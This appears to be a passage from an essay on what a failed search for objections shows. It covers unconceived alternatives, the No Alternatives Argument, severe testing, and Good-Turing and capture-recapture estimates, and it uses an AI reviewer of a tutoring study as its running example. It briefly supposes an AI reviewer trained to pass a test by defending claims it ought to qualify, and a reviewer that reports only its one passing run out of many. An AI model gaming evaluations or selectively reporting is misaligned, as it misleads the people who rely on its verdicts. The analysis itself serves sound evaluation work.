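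One form of inference he accepts is the statistical syllogism, which goes from "most As are Bs" and "this is an A" to "this is probably a B". If 95% of the conclusions that passed a comparable search had stood up to later criticism, the reviewer could infer that this one probably will too. But the reviewer would need to know that success rate, and answering 12 objections does not establish it.

Calling a conclusion "accepted for now" also invites other people to keep looking for objections, while calling it "robust" suggests that they can stop. Pollock's policy of acting now and retracting later works best if someone keeps looking and the action can be reversed. A school can easily drop the programme after a week's trial, but not after signing a ten-year contract.

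### How often past searches have missed something

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a poor record of thinking of alternatives to their own theories. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) describes the target of Stanford's argument as eliminative inference, in which scientists refute all but one of the available theories and accept the one left. Such inference is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible theories. An evaluator who accepts a conclusion because every known objection has failed relies on a similar condition.

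Stanford's main cases come from early research on heredity. Darwin thought that features of the parents' bodies directly caused the matching features in their offspring, and did not consider that both might have a common cause in inherited material. Francis Galton and August Weismann overlooked other possibilities that biologists later accepted. Stanford counts only serious scientific theories as alternatives, not far-fetched possibilities such as all experience being a dream, and the theories overlooked in these cases were serious because scientists later accepted them. He infers from such cases that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, and that we should not fully believe their most fundamental theories.

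In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* (2014), Mizrahi applies the same reasoning to philosophy. For example, most philosophers are said to have accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published a serious objection in 1963. A. J. Ayer defended his criterion of meaning in both the 1936 and 1946 editions of a book before Alonzo Church raised a serious objection to it in 1949. Mizrahi infers that current philosophical theories probably face serious objections that nobody has thought of, and that we should therefore not believe these theories.

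Mizrahi also concludes that defending a claim is not the same as supporting it. The philosopher William Alston answered seven objections to the view that perceiving God can justify beliefs about God, but Mizrahi cites two more that Alston had not anticipated. However many objections someone answers, there is probably another. Mizrahi compares answering objections to drawing balls from an urn with one red ball and 100 blue ones. If you replace every blue ball you draw with another blue one, your chance of drawing the red one never changes. Likewise, he says, answering an objection does not make a theory more likely to be true, because there is always another.

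Mizrahi is right that a reply to an objection is not usually a positive reason for the conclusion, but the urn comparison assumes too much. Suppose a theory faces ten known objections, each with an independent 10% chance of being sound, and there is an 80% chance that some unknown objection is sound. The chance that the theory faces no sound objection is then about 7.0%. Refuting one of the known objections raises this chance to about 7.7%. The improvement is small, but it would be zero only if a sound unknown objection were certain to exist, and Mizrahi's historical argument shows at most that one is probable.

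Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016), uses the parallel to argue against Stanford. If Stanford's argument from the history of science is good, then so is the argument from the history of philosophy, and we should not believe current philosophical theories. But the view that we should not believe current scientific theories is itself a philosophical theory, so anyone who uses Stanford's argument to support it also has a reason not to believe it.

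The argument is a problem for Stanford, but it should not reassure an evaluator much. Its conclusion is that we should suspend judgement about a sceptical view, which does not show that scientists or philosophers have thought of everything. It also depends on the two historical arguments being equally good, and they could be equally bad. In a separate paper, *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi accuses Stanford of picking cases that suit his conclusion. Mizrahi's own lists of philosophical theories are open to the same charge, because he chose theories that had met serious objections. He also gives examples of serious objections but no test for which objections are serious, so it would be hard to draw a fairer sample.

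Ruhmkorff had already raised a more basic problem with Stanford's argument. Even if individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, it does not follow that there are always alternatives to notice. Suppose there were only four plausible theories of heredity, and scientists discovered them one at a time, each replacing the one before. Looking back, we would see three failures to think of the next theory, as we would expect from Stanford's argument, but the fourth theory would have no unknown rivals.

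Stanford's choice of cases hides this possibility, because he looks at theories that scientists later replaced, and each of those had a rival that was unknown at the time. A fair sample would include theories that scientists still accept, but nobody can say for certain whether those have unknown rivals. Ruhmkorff adds that a scientific community may find over decades what each member would miss. He does not claim that this settles the matter in favour of current theories. Anyone who fully believes a theory because its rivals have failed still needs a reason to think that others are unlikely, and he says that defenders of science have not given one.

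History does not show that there is always another objection, but an evaluator who wants to call a conclusion robust cannot treat that as evidence that the list is complete. The grand theories of science and philosophy are also a poor guide to the tutoring study. It would be more useful to know how often education studies have met a decisive new objection to their conclusions after passing review. A further question is whether a long, failed search can itself be evidence that few objections remain, as the No Alternatives Argument holds.

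Even a complete list of objections would not be enough if the evaluator misjudged what was on it. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* describes cases in which scientists considered and rejected the theory that was eventually accepted. Ptolemy considered the right objection to his own astronomy, that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, but dismissed it, arguing that it conflicted with accepted observations.

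### Lists fixed by the type of argument

Some lists of objections are complete by design. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues sorted everyday arguments into types called argumentation schemes, each with its own critical questions. For an argument from expert opinion, these include whether the person is an expert, whether the claim falls within their field and whether other experts agree. Lara's three questions about a controlled experiment work similarly. Once an evaluator knows an argument's type, it can go through all the questions for that type and stop.

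Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well AI models could answer such questions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer and collected each model's verdict, the reasoning before it, and the justification for it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main scheme in each reasoning and justification text and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model under test then answered them.

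Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored each defence on criteria from Govier's work on argument: whether its claims were acceptable, relevant, and adequate grounds for the conclusion. They also judged each defence as a whole. This produced 6,778 assessments, each by one judge of one defence. A defence failed an assessment if it received the lowest score on at least one criterion, which happened in 18.2% of assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of the failures.

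The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of 3,389 paired cells, and people decided the other 352. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two judges who each failed 18.2% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed most where failures were common, on about 29% of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30% of those by Llama 3.3. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, the study could not test whether verdicts that survive the questions are more likely to be right.

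Passing was not a demanding standard either. Qwen 3.6 Plus failed in only 3.3% of its cells, but it averaged about 0.56 on whether its defence as a whole dealt adequately with the questions, where 0.5 means "partially met" and 1 means "fully met". A defence can therefore pass while leaving much of the questioning unresolved. Henselmans and colleagues describe the test as a "minimal filter" that catches defences which contradict themselves or rest on false premises.

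The way the list is drawn up also limits which objections it can include. The judge had to adapt the questions without introducing facts absent from the dilemma, so no objection could rest on new information. The questions also depended on which scheme the judge picked. It chose from 13 schemes, and if none fitted it could turn to about 45 others, some of which may have had no critical questions. A defence assessed under a scheme without questions would survive every objection on its list only because the list was empty.

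Even the same verdict can come with different lists of questions. For each model, the reasoning and the later justification fell under different schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, so the questions the model had to answer depended on which text the judge examined. Henselmans and colleagues found no scheme that was much easier to defend than the others, so models did not seem to gain an advantage from this difference. But the difference shows that each list belongs to a particular way of arguing for a conclusion. A critic of the conclusion itself could ask the questions that go with any of the possible arguments for it.

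Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and models usually lost marks for qualifying their claims under questioning rather than for contradicting themselves. Some of this qualifying is evasion, but narrowing a claim is the right response when a question exposes a real weakness. The scoring had no way to separate the two, so an AI reviewer trained to pass such a test might learn to defend a conclusion it ought to qualify.

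A pass does support a version of claim 2 in which the class consists of one scheme's critical questions. This is useful because it commits the evaluator to addressing objections it did not choose. Calling the tutoring conclusion robust on that basis would still require the closure assumption for all objections outside the scheme.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics has a much stronger form of closed list. A formal proof is a finite series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps or from the axioms by a fixed rule. A proof with 10,000 steps has 10,000 places where a critic could say that a step does not follow, and a proof checker such as Lean tests every one. If every step passes, an evaluator can say that the derivation withstands all objections of this kind, including those that no critic has raised.

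This is compatible with Reiter and Israel's result, because checking a given proof is a finite, mechanical task even though it is impossible to establish in general that a formula has no proof. Deductive arguments also cannot lose their force in the way the tutoring study's argument did. As Pollock points out, new information can overturn the conclusion of a defeasible argument without refuting any of its premises. Someone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deductive argument must also reject a premise.

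The formal statement may still not express what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that the programme never lowers a pupil's score. They define the gain as the score after the programme minus the score before it, and try to prove in Lean that the gain is never negative. If they have declared the scores as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean evaluates 60 − 70 as 0. The theorem is then true for any scores, including those of a pupil who fell from 70 to 60. Lean will accept the proof, which is valid but establishes nothing about the programme.

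To catch this, somebody has to compare the formal definitions with the intended claim. They can test the definitions on cases where they already know the answer, such as the pupil who lost ten points, and they can prove that the definitions behave as expected in general. These checks can be very effective, and they only require people to examine the statement and its definitions, which may be far shorter than the proof. But the intended claim exists only in ordinary language and in the author's mind, so there is no complete list of the ways a formal statement might depart from it.

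## What a failed search for objections is evidence of

An evaluator that cannot list every objection can still ask how likely its search was to find a decisive one if one existed. The AI reviewer's failure to find a decisive objection to the tutoring study is good evidence that there is none if the reviewer would almost certainly have found one, but weak evidence if it would probably have missed it.

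### The basic formula

Here, a sound objection is one that has no good reply. Suppose an editor has 100 papers, and 50 of them face at least one sound objection. A reviewer finds such an objection in 90% of the papers that have one, so it catches 45 and misses 5. It never mistakes a bad objection for a sound one, so it passes all of the other 50. Of the 55 papers that pass, 50 (about 91%) face no sound objection.

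The general formula has two inputs. The prior probability p is the chance, before the search, that no sound objection exists. The detection probability d is the chance that the search would find a sound objection, and recognise it as sound, if one existed. A search can come up empty because there is nothing to find, which has probability p, or because it misses something, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability that no sound objection exists, given that the search found none, is therefore

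p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

| p | d | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the search is as good as in the first, but most of the papers are bad. Out of 100 papers, the reviewer passes all 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so a paper that passes is only slightly more likely than not to be good.

A failed search multiplies the odds that no sound objection exists by 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d is 0.9 and about 1.4 when d is 0.3. An editor who wants to be 95% sure that no sound objection exists needs a d of about 0.95 if p is 0.5, and about 0.994 if p is 0.1.

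*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. By the formula, the motto is false whenever d is above 0 and p is between 0 and 1, but it is nearly true when d is small. If d is 0.01, for example, a failed search raises p from 0.5 to only 0.503.

The formula assumes no false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of the good papers, it passes 40 of them along with the 5 bad ones it missed, and the 91% falls only to 89%. But a harsh reviewer may be no better than a lenient one at telling good papers from bad. If it rejects 90% of both, it passes 5 of each, and the editor is back at 50%.

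### Raising an objection and recognising that it is sound

The detection probability d is the product of two chances: that the reviewer raises a sound objection if there is one, and that it recognises the objection as sound once raised. If it raises 90% of sound objections but then dismisses half of those with bad replies, d is 0.45, and a failed search raises p from 0.5 to 0.65.

Such a reviewer would gain little from brainstorming more objections. The result would be only 0.67 if it raised every sound objection, but 0.84 if it instead recognised 90% of the sound objections it raised. Ptolemy, for example, failed to recognise a sound objection when he dismissed the right one to his own astronomy.

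The AI reviewer's 12 answered objections are therefore ambiguous evidence. They show that it can raise objections, but it also wrote and judged the replies, and a reviewer that accepts any fluent reply would have produced the same report. An editor could plant errors in papers to estimate how often the reviewer raises them, and give it objections known to be sound to estimate how often it concedes them.

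### Repeated searches and shared blind spots

If ten searches each have a d of 0.5 and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten miss a sound objection is 1 in 1,024. Ten failed searches then raise p from 0.5 to 0.999. Under these assumptions, repeating the search seems to be an easy substitute for a good reviewer.

But repeated runs of one AI system are unlikely to be independent. Suppose every search misses the same 20% of sound objections and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others.

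| Failed searches | No blind spot | 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.83 |

With the blind spot, repeated runs cannot raise the probability above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.833. One more failed search, by a different reviewer who catches half of the objections in the blind spot, would raise that limit to about 0.91.

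A blind spot also stops repeated searches from settling disagreements about p. Suppose one editor starts at 0.9 and another at 0.1. Ten independent failed searches would bring both above 0.99, but with the blind spot they end at about 0.98 and 0.36. Linnemann and Wuthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe a similar problem in frontier research, using gravitational wave research as their case. Abundant data tend to bring people with different priors into agreement, but where data are scarce the verdict can still depend on the prior.

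### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory that they cannot yet test, partly because years of work have produced no rival. According to Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s on, and strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a Higgs particle. The argument is close to the one an evaluator makes when it infers from a failed search that few objections remain. Dawid and colleagues show when such a failure supports a theory H, using four variables:

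- T says that H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F says that scientists have not found an alternative to H that meets the same theoretical constraints, explains the same data and predicts the outcomes of certain experiments.
- Y is the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which covers the complexity of the problem, the cleverness of the scientists and their resources. (It is unrelated to the detection probability d.)

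They make five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows Y, learning F does not change the probability of T.
2. D and Y are independent.
3. F does not become more likely as Y increases, or less likely as D increases.
4. T does not become more likely as Y increases.
5. There are two values of Y, both with some probability, such that the smaller one makes T more likely and also makes F more likely at some level of difficulty.

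From these assumptions they prove that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failure to find an alternative makes H more probable. Let t_i be the probability of T if there are i alternatives, and f_ij the probability of F if there are i alternatives and the difficulty is j. The difference between P(T and F) and P(T)P(F) is half of a sum over all pairs i and k and all difficulties j. Each term is (t_i − t_k)(f_ij − f_kj), weighted by the probabilities of i, k and j. Neither t_i nor f_ij increases with i, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. The fifth assumption makes at least one product positive, so the sum is positive.

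The theorem also holds for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain that there are. Dawid and colleagues therefore conclude that only a dogmatic sceptic can deny that the argument is valid.

### When the problem was merely hard

The search may also have failed because the problem was too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues point out that F supports this explanation too, and may support it more than it supports H.

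The same thing can happen in a review. Suppose p is 0.1, and the editor thinks the AI reviewer is equally likely to be strong, with a d of 0.9, or weak, with a d of 0.1. After a failed search, the probability that no sound objection exists rises from 10% to 18%, while the probability that the reviewer is weak rises from 50% to 83%. The editor has learned far more about the reviewer than about the paper if the increases are measured in percentage points, but slightly more about the paper if they are measured as ratios. Dawid and colleagues say that a general comparison is hard to prove because the result depends on the numbers and on how one measures support.

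The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives is also doubtful for reviews, because a complicated study has more places for a flaw and makes each flaw harder to see. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, proves a more general theorem without this assumption. A failed search can therefore still count as evidence, but its strength depends on how difficulty and the number of alternatives are related. Suppose d is 0.9 for simple papers and 0.2 for complicated ones, and 80% of the papers with sound objections are complicated. The right d for the formula is then 0.34. An editor who averaged over equal numbers of simple and complicated papers would get 0.55 and trust the reviewer too much.

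### From rival theories to objections

To apply the theorem to objections, let Y be the number of sound objections, F the failure to find one, and T the claim that none exists. T has probability 1 when Y is 0 and probability 0 otherwise. If there are no false alarms, F has probability 1 when Y is 0 and probability 1 − d otherwise. With these values, P(T | F) reduces to the basic formula.

This version avoids the main criticism of the original. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* asks why having fewer rivals should make a theory more probable, as the fourth and fifth assumptions require. Dawid and colleagues anticipate the question and answer that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the right theory, so they are more likely to have picked it if there are few to pick from. But this treats scientists' choice of H as evidence for H. The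 argument was meant to persuade empiricists who accept only evidence from a theory's own subject matter, and they would reject that. The other obvious defence is to give every rival an equal chance, which van Basshuysen finds no more convincing.

He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply a background hypothesis. Ruling out the first makes the background hypothesis less likely, and he argues that hypotheses two to five should therefore lose probability, even though they now have fewer rivals. This counts the same evidence twice, since the background hypothesis became less likely only because the first hypothesis was ruled out. Ordinary updating on that fact raises each of the other nine from 10% to about 11%. His more general complaint still holds, since logic doesn't require a theory to become more likely when it has fewer rivals.

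For objections, the link between T and Y needs no such defence, because T simply means that Y is 0. The mapping fails in other places:

- A theory can be right although it has rivals, so a physicist can gain confidence by learning that there are probably 2 rivals and not 20. One sound objection is enough to defeat a conclusion, so learning that there are 2 and not 20 does not save it. The evaluator needs some prior probability that there are none at all.
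- The absence of a sound objection does not make a conclusion true. The tutoring programme might fail to work although nothing in the available evidence shows this. If T meant that the programme works, van Basshuysen's question would return.
- The original argument concerns a whole scientific community that has searched hard for a long time. One AI reviewer that has read a paper once has made a much weaker search.

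Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, had already applied the theorem to the number of good arguments for a hypothesis, proving that failing to find any can count against it. The same reasoning, applied to the opposite hypothesis, implies that failing to find objections to a conclusion can count in its favour. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, denies that the analogy between arguments and rival theories holds.

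Eva and Hartmann also warn that someone who has found no good argument for or against a claim cannot count only one of those failures as evidence. A reviewer that finds no objection to the claim that the programme will still be in use in 30 years should also ask whether it has found any reason to believe the claim.

### How much support the argument gives

Menon's main criticism is that the theorem guarantees some support but not a useful amount, since an increase in probability from 0.5 to 0.503 satisfies it. Menon also argues that the support is significant only if the priors for the number of alternatives are chosen implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful research field.

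This reply makes the argument depend on a track record. Dawid had already conceded in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that the No Alternatives Argument cannot be shown to give significant support by itself. It has to be combined with other arguments, such as a "meta-inductive" one. If similar theories in the same field have repeatedly passed later tests, this suggests that scientists there do not usually overlook many alternatives. For an AI reviewer, the equivalent would be a record of how its past verdicts on similar papers turned out. Without one, the editor has to guess both p and d.

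People can also make a search fail by restricting what counts. *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment* (De Baerdemaeker and Dawid, 2022) discusses modified Newtonian dynamics, a minority theory in cosmology that changes the laws of motion to explain why the outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter would lead one to expect. Most cosmologists prefer to explain this by unseen dark matter. Some defenders of the minority theory reject dark matter as unfalsifiable, which leaves their own theory without a rival. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that the conditions used to exclude dark matter have no bearing on which theory is likely to be right. An AI reviewer would make a similar mistake if it counted only objections backed by a published study and then reported that it had found none. That rule would exclude the worry that the tutoring pupils were volunteers, which is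 no less serious for being unpublished.

### Arguments from ignorance

Concluding that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false is a traditional fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) explains that Walton, whose lists of critical questions the previous section described, started from the observation that some arguments of this form are plausible. For example, if a school's register does not list a pupil, it is reasonable to conclude that the pupil does not attend the school.

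The usual test is a closure principle, which *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". *Arguing from Ignorance* names two conditions for a good argument of this kind, that the information searched contains everything relevant (a closed world assumption) and that the search was extensive. The school register meets both, because the school adds every pupil to it and anyone can read it through.

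These conditions correspond to two parts of d. Suppose 80% of possible sound objections are of kinds on the reviewer's list, and the reviewer would detect 95% of those. Then d is 0.76, and a failed search raises p from 0.5 to 0.81. If both conditions held perfectly, d would be 1, and for any p above 0 a failed search would prove that no sound objection exists. This is why Walton's approach can do without priors in the clearest cases. When the conditions hold only roughly, the prior matters. With the same d of 0.76, a failed search raises p from 0.1 to only 0.32.

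*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are good even where the closure principle fails. The presumption of innocence may be the most familiar example. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution has not proved its case, without assuming that the prosecution would have proved it if the defendant were guilty. Like the fair procedures that Loui defends, such a rule can justify a decision without making the conclusion behind it more likely to be true.

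### Severe tests and the use of priors

The philosopher Deborah Mayo requires something very similar to a high detection probability. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and it would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) says that a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. This earlier version is even closer to d.

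On this view, it is not enough that the reviewer sincerely tried to find objections, or that the conclusion survived criticism better than its competitors did. Mayo (2006) points out that the best survivor may still have been "very poorly probed". In an example from the 2025 paper, seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90% of swans are white over that competitor as strongly as possible. But it hardly tests the 90% figure against all the other percentages. Answering 12 objections likewise leaves a conclusion untested against objections of other kinds.

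Severity also depends on the type of error. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives a formula in which a hypothesis that passes a statistical test has a separate severity for each way it might be false. A reviewer might catch 95% of arithmetic mistakes but only 20% of problems with how researchers chose their subjects. Reporting both figures would be more useful than averaging them, particularly for the tutoring study, where the choice of pupils is the main worry.

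Mayo's account highlights selective reporting, which is easy to miss in the basic formula. Suppose again that a reviewer with a d of 0.5 runs ten independent searches. If it passes the paper only when all ten find nothing, the whole procedure has a d of 0.999. If it passes the paper when any one of the ten finds nothing, and reports only that run, a flawed paper will pass 99.9% of the time. The procedure's d is then about 0.001, and an editor who starts at 0.5 should stay at about 0.5. The report of the successful run could look the same in both cases, so the editor needs to know how many runs there were and what would have happened if one had failed.

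So far Mayo's account and the formula agree, but they differ over p. Mayo treats the quantity that a hypothesis describes as fixed, and gives it no prior probability unless it is the outcome of some random process. Severity is meant to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) says that a claim may be probable and still "terribly tested by these data". For example, if p is 0.99 and d is 0.01, the formula gives 0.99 after a failed search, but the search contributed almost nothing. If p is 0.1 and d is 0.9, the search was a fairly demanding test, yet the formula gives only 0.53.

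Critics have accused methods like Mayo's of the base-rate fallacy, which here would mean taking a high d to make the conclusion probable while ignoring how many conclusions of that kind are flawed. Dethier reviews the dispute between Mayo and two of these critics, Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein, and finds that Howson misunderstood the classical statistics he was attacking. Achinstein's version of the objection is better, Dethier finds, but it relies on a largely undefended assumption about what we care about when we evaluate hypotheses. Mayo's positive arguments are no more decisive, however, and unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already favour the classical view.

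An editor deciding which papers to publish needs to know how many of those that pass will turn out to be flawed, which depends on p. If the editor draws papers from a pool with a known rate of flaws, p is an ordinary frequency, though Mayo would still deny that it measures how well any one paper has been tested. The reviewer, however, can be held accountable for its own search, and it can report an estimate of d without having to agree with the editor about p. If it reports only that the conclusion is "robust", the editor cannot tell whether it searched well or merely expected the paper to be good.

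## Estimating how many objections remain unfound

The AI reviewer can learn something about what it has missed from the record of its search. If its latest objections to the tutoring study mostly repeat earlier ones, it is probably running out of new ones. If most of them are new, there must be more to find. Statisticians have methods for quantifying this intuition, and an evaluator can use them without choosing a prior probability.

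### The chance that the next objection is new

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied such methods to software testing. A fuzzer tests software by running it on huge numbers of random inputs. If it finds no faults in a week, its user can't tell whether the software has none or the fuzzer needs more time. Ecologists counting insect species in a rainforest have a similar problem, because they can catch only some of the insects and most species are rare. *STADS* therefore treats each input as a captured insect and each path an input can take through the program as a species.

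The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The estimated chance that the next draw belongs to a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws.

Suppose the editor has the AI reviewer generate 100 objections to the tutoring study, each in a fresh run without access to the others. They fall into 14 kinds, 5 of which appear only once. The chance that the next objection is of a new kind is then about 5%. To see why, pick one of the 100 at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if its kind appears once, which is true of 5 of the 100 objections. The next objection is in almost the same position, except that it follows 100 others instead of 99.

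Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was below 1 in a million. These figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would reveal a new kind of crash, since an input that did so would also take a new path.

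The estimate can be unreliable when there are few draws. If the reviewer's first five objections are all about the sample size, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With 100 draws, the true chance is within 52 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence, which is almost no guarantee. The error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points at the same confidence takes about 10,300 draws.

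A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are missing. The estimate is roughly the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If 3 of the reviewer's 14 kinds appear exactly twice, the formula gives about 4 missing kinds. Together they would make up about 5% of future objections, or a little over 1% each on average. Estimated totals can change considerably as a search continues. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

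Both formulas require the user to decide which objections count as the same kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good-Turing to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet unfamiliar conditions, treats defining the kinds as a key step. Suppose three of the reviewer's one-off objections are that the tutored pupils were keener, that they were richer and that their parents were more ambitious. If the editor counts these as one kind, because they all concern who chose the programme, only 2 kinds appear once and the estimate falls from 5% to 2%.

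The problem also arises in real reviews. In *IACDM* (2026), which describes a method for developing software with AI, evaluators decided which of 1,029 reported defects were the same. Merging every pair that any evaluator considered identical left 668. An editor who merges objections should at least check that one reply answers all of them. Otherwise a known kind of objection may include one that has not been answered.

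### How rare a sound objection could still be

The editor may care more about sound objections than about new kinds of objection. Suppose the reviewer generates 300 independent objections and every one has a good reply. If 1% of the objections it tends to generate were sound, the chance of finding no sound ones among 300 would be only 4.9%. The editor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n independent tries produce no sound objections, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

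The rule is a poor approximation for very small n, but the exact calculation is easy. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares safety tests that give a language model each prompt 3 times with tests that do so 100 times. Three safe answers show only that the failure rate for a prompt is below 63%, while 100 show that it is below 3%. The paper finds that estimated failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests testers could stop there. But an estimate can stabilize at zero while the true rate is still worrying, since 20 safe answers are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

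The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every sound objection it raises. If it recognises only half of them, 300 apparent successes put the rate below 2% instead of 1%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, observed no errors and gives an upper bound of about 2.1%, on the similar condition that the trials were independent and the checking was complete.

Even a correct bound of 1% gives much less assurance than it seems to, because one sound objection is enough to defeat the conclusion. Suppose the only sound objection makes up 0.1% of the objections the reviewer generates. A search of 300 draws has a 74% chance of missing it. If the paper is published and 1,000 readers each raise one objection drawn in the same way, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will raise the sound one.

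AI developers have the same difficulty when they test a model on far fewer queries than its users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query a continuous risk score, even if the model's answer was harmless, and extrapolates how the highest scores grow with the number of queries. An evaluator could try something similar by scoring how close each failed objection came to succeeding. Three hundred objections that were all easy to answer would then be stronger evidence for the conclusion than 300 that included several near successes, although the rule of three gives the same bound for both.

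### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. An editor can estimate the number of objections in the same way, using two reviewers. Suppose the first finds 10 objections, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about 40% of all objections. If the 8 are 40% of the total, there are 20 objections. The two reviewers have found 14 of them, so 6 remain unfound.

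This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Douglas Chapman's version, meant to correct for small counts, gives 18.8 here. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 design reviews, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those reviews, so the estimates could not be checked.

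The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an objection the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. This is probably false when the reviewers have similar training. Suppose they again find 10 and 8 objections, but 7 are on both lists because both reviewers were taught to look for them. The estimated total is then 80/7, or about 11.4. Together they have found 11 objections, three fewer than in the first example, yet the estimated number unfound has fallen from 6 to less than 1.

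AI reviewers can be very similar in this respect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on about 1,000 items and found that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If models also overlook the same objections, those objections will be missing from every list, and the lists will overlap more than independent reviewers' lists would.

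Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how this kind of dependence affects capture-recapture. The study concerns AI agents' actions that are missing from all their logs, rather than unfound objections, but it has the advantage that the true number is known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while two logging systems tracked the actions. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both systems' relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so the logs tended to lose the same actions.

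On average, about 56 of the 316 to 353 actions in a run appeared in neither log. An estimate based on the overlap between the logs fell short of the true total by 54, and its 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs.

Theodoro then combined the two logs into one list and compared it with a different kind of record, the final state of the agents' environment. This record misses actions that were later undone, but it does not depend on the relays. The new interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting them all as failures gives 269 out of 300.

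An editor could copy this design by combining the lists of similar AI reviewers and comparing the result with the list of someone who works differently, such as a statistician who reanalyses the data. Suppose the two AI reviewers have found 11 objections between them, and the statistician finds 6, including 3 of those 11. The estimated total is 22, of which the three reviewers have found 14. This comparison suggests that the AI reviewers found half of the objections, although they had seemed to have found nearly all of them.

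Even with a different kind of reviewer, the estimate is good only if the statistician is about as likely to find the objections the AI reviewers missed as the ones they found. In simulations, Theodoro broke the corresponding assumption by making the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The share of intervals containing the true total fell to 19%, although the intervals were barely wider than before. The editor therefore has to examine how the reviewers work, because the estimate itself does not show whether its assumptions hold.

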